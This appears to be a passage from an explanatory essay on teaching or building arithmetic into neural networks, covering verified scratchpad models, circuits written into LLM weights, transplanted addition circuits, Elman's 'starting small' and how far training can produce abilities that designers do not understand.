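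The model receives nothing else, so the number of possible inputs is limited. Each of the two cells for digits may hold one of ten digits or be blank, and the carry is 0 or 1, which makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. All the procedures together, including multiplication and division, need 2,446. Mohsenvand proved in Lean that a model that handles every input correctly will solve every problem correctly, whatever its length, provided the surrounding program is correct. The model handled every input correctly in a check that took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

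The method is slow for such simple work. On the laptop, adding or subtracting numbers of up to 20 digits typically took two seconds, and dividing to ten decimal places took seven. Training for arithmetic also harmed other abilities, and an early version scored 16.4 points lower on a test of following instructions. Mohsenvand solved this with a switch that cancels the added weights when the sheet is not in use. But a version that learned when to use the sheet still lost 5.8 points on school word problems. The proof also covers only the steps after the right numbers are on the sheet, so it does not help a model that misunderstands the question.

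### Building a circuit into the network

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, wrote arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of two language models, with three and four billion parameters, without any training. The layers of a language model rescale their signals by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so a circuit cannot rely on a signal of 7 to mean the number 7. Sah's circuits therefore send a reference signal of 1 along with each number. If a layer multiplies the 7 and the 1 by 20, they become 140 and 20, and their ratio is still 7. The circuits use their own added channels so that they don't disturb the signals the models use for language.

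On 1,200 six-digit problems, the two models got 99.17 and 100 percent right. The ten errors disappeared when the circuit ran at higher numerical precision. Training the same models on 12,800 examples brought their scores to only 42.2 and 61.7 percent. The circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 tests on other material. However, they use extra memory, handle only numbers up to a length fixed in advance, and cannot divide. Sah could write the circuits because people know exactly how to add and multiply, and the method does not work for abilities that nobody can write down as a circuit.

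Engineers can also copy a circuit from a trained network into a new one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tested whether this helps the new network learn in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They copied the weights of a small, accurate addition network into the first two layers and first three attention heads of a new network, which usually had three layers and four heads. Then they trained the new network on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. The table compares the results with those of networks that learned both operations from random weights.

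| Digits | Subtraction errors per million, random start | Subtraction errors per million, copied circuit | Addition errors per million, random start | Addition errors per million, copied circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 to 5 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,196 | 0 | 50 |
| 9 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 295 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 13 | 1,120 | 0 | 11,066 |

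Most of the networks with copied circuits learned subtraction well, but the table shows no consistent advantage over a random start. They did better at seven, nine and ten digits and much worse at eight and eleven. The eleven-digit network got more than 1 percent of additions wrong, although it had begun with a circuit for addition. There were six networks with copied circuits for six digits but only one for each of the other lengths, so chance may explain much of the variation.

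The new networks used the components copied into them. In one network, 42 of the 48 still helped with addition, and 40 helped with subtractions that had a positive answer. Components that had added two digits came to subtract them as well. But networks that started from random weights also ended up sharing components between the two operations, so the sharing did not require the transplant.

Quirke and colleagues tried to keep a verified circuit intact while the rest of the network learned around it, by restoring the copied weights every 100 training steps. When they restored all the copied weights, the network made 3,120 subtraction errors per million. The network apparently had to change the circuit to use it well, and once training has changed a circuit, someone has to verify it again. All these networks had about ten million weights, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that the results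 apply to large language models.

### Limits worth keeping

Mohsenvand's guarantee depends on a limit that the designer imposed. The system can be verified because its working memory is very small. At each step, the model has access to three cells and none of its earlier steps, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought has access to everything it has written. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can establish that a chain-of-thought model is always right. The proof constructs models that, for example, pass every test of up to 16 steps and fail at step 17.

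A large working memory could also require a lot of computation. Bostrom expects digital minds to have larger working memories than people and thinks this might let them grasp complicated relationships intuitively. But suppose a mind automatically considers every combination of the items it is holding. It would consider 16 combinations for four items, counting the empty one, and about a trillion for 40. Nobody knows whether human thought works like this. If it does, designers who wanted to give a mind a much larger memory would also need a way for it to ignore most of the combinations.

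Limits might help learning as well. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network on an artificial language with complex sentences, and it failed to learn the language. It succeeded if he began with simple sentences, or if he erased its running summary of earlier words after every third or fourth word at first and less often later. Elman called this "starting small". He suggested that a short memory helps children in the same way, by leading them to learn simple patterns before complex ones.

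Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks could learn complex sentences from the beginning without such help. Starting with simple sentences made the results worse, especially when the language was made more like English by restricting which words could sensibly go together. Rohde and Plaut attributed Elman's failure partly to his training settings, such as initial weights very close to zero. If they are right, the small start compensated for a problem that better settings would have avoided.

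Recent work with transformers gives the idea some support. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) made attention to earlier words fade with distance. The training text came from BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the language a child encounters. Across training runs, transformers with fading memory consistently predicted text better and did better on grammar tests, but only if they also kept a perfect record of the last three to seven words. The benefit therefore came from a particular pattern of forgetting, and the result does not show that this pattern would help a model with far more text to learn from.

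The same change made the networks worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, even though it made their memory more like a person's. A designer who wants a machine to resemble people, as Turing's imitation game requires, cannot assume that adding a human limit will help.

### Minds that nobody planned

Designers have human limits too. They can hold only a few items in working memory, and according to Yudkowsky they write programs almost blind. He considers whether evolution could produce general intelligence while human design never could, though he treats this as unlikely. These limits would be a serious obstacle if people had to understand every part of a mind before they could build it.

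Training gets round much of this obstacle. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs "just math"?* points out that people can train an AI to play good chess without understanding why it works. The addition networks are an even clearer case, because researchers later worked out what the networks had learned. Quirke and colleagues' networks handle carries from left to right, the opposite of what schools teach, and the researchers had not planned this method. When they wrote it as an ordinary program, it did a million additions without an error. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the same basic circuit, so the result was not an accident of one training run.

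People still contributed a great deal. Quirke and colleagues added the extra examples of long carry chains after noticing that early networks failed on them. They could do this because they already knew the right answers, as did the researchers who used running sums to teach multiplication.

Understanding the result also took a lot of work. Quirke and colleagues examined only four of their 46 networks in depth, and their first map of one network's subtraction circuit missed about ten important components. Several of these did the same job, so disabling any one of them made little difference. That network was tiny, and people fully understand the task it did. But training could give a large model a new ability that nobody planned, and its makers might be unable to tell how reliable it is.

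An AI might take over some of the design work. Yudkowsky expected that an early AI would have to start by redesigning small parts of itself, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers. The AI agent that designed a tiny adder had a similar task, although it wasn't redesigning itself. Anyone can check an adder against known sums, but nobody has a comparable list of right answers for a whole mind.
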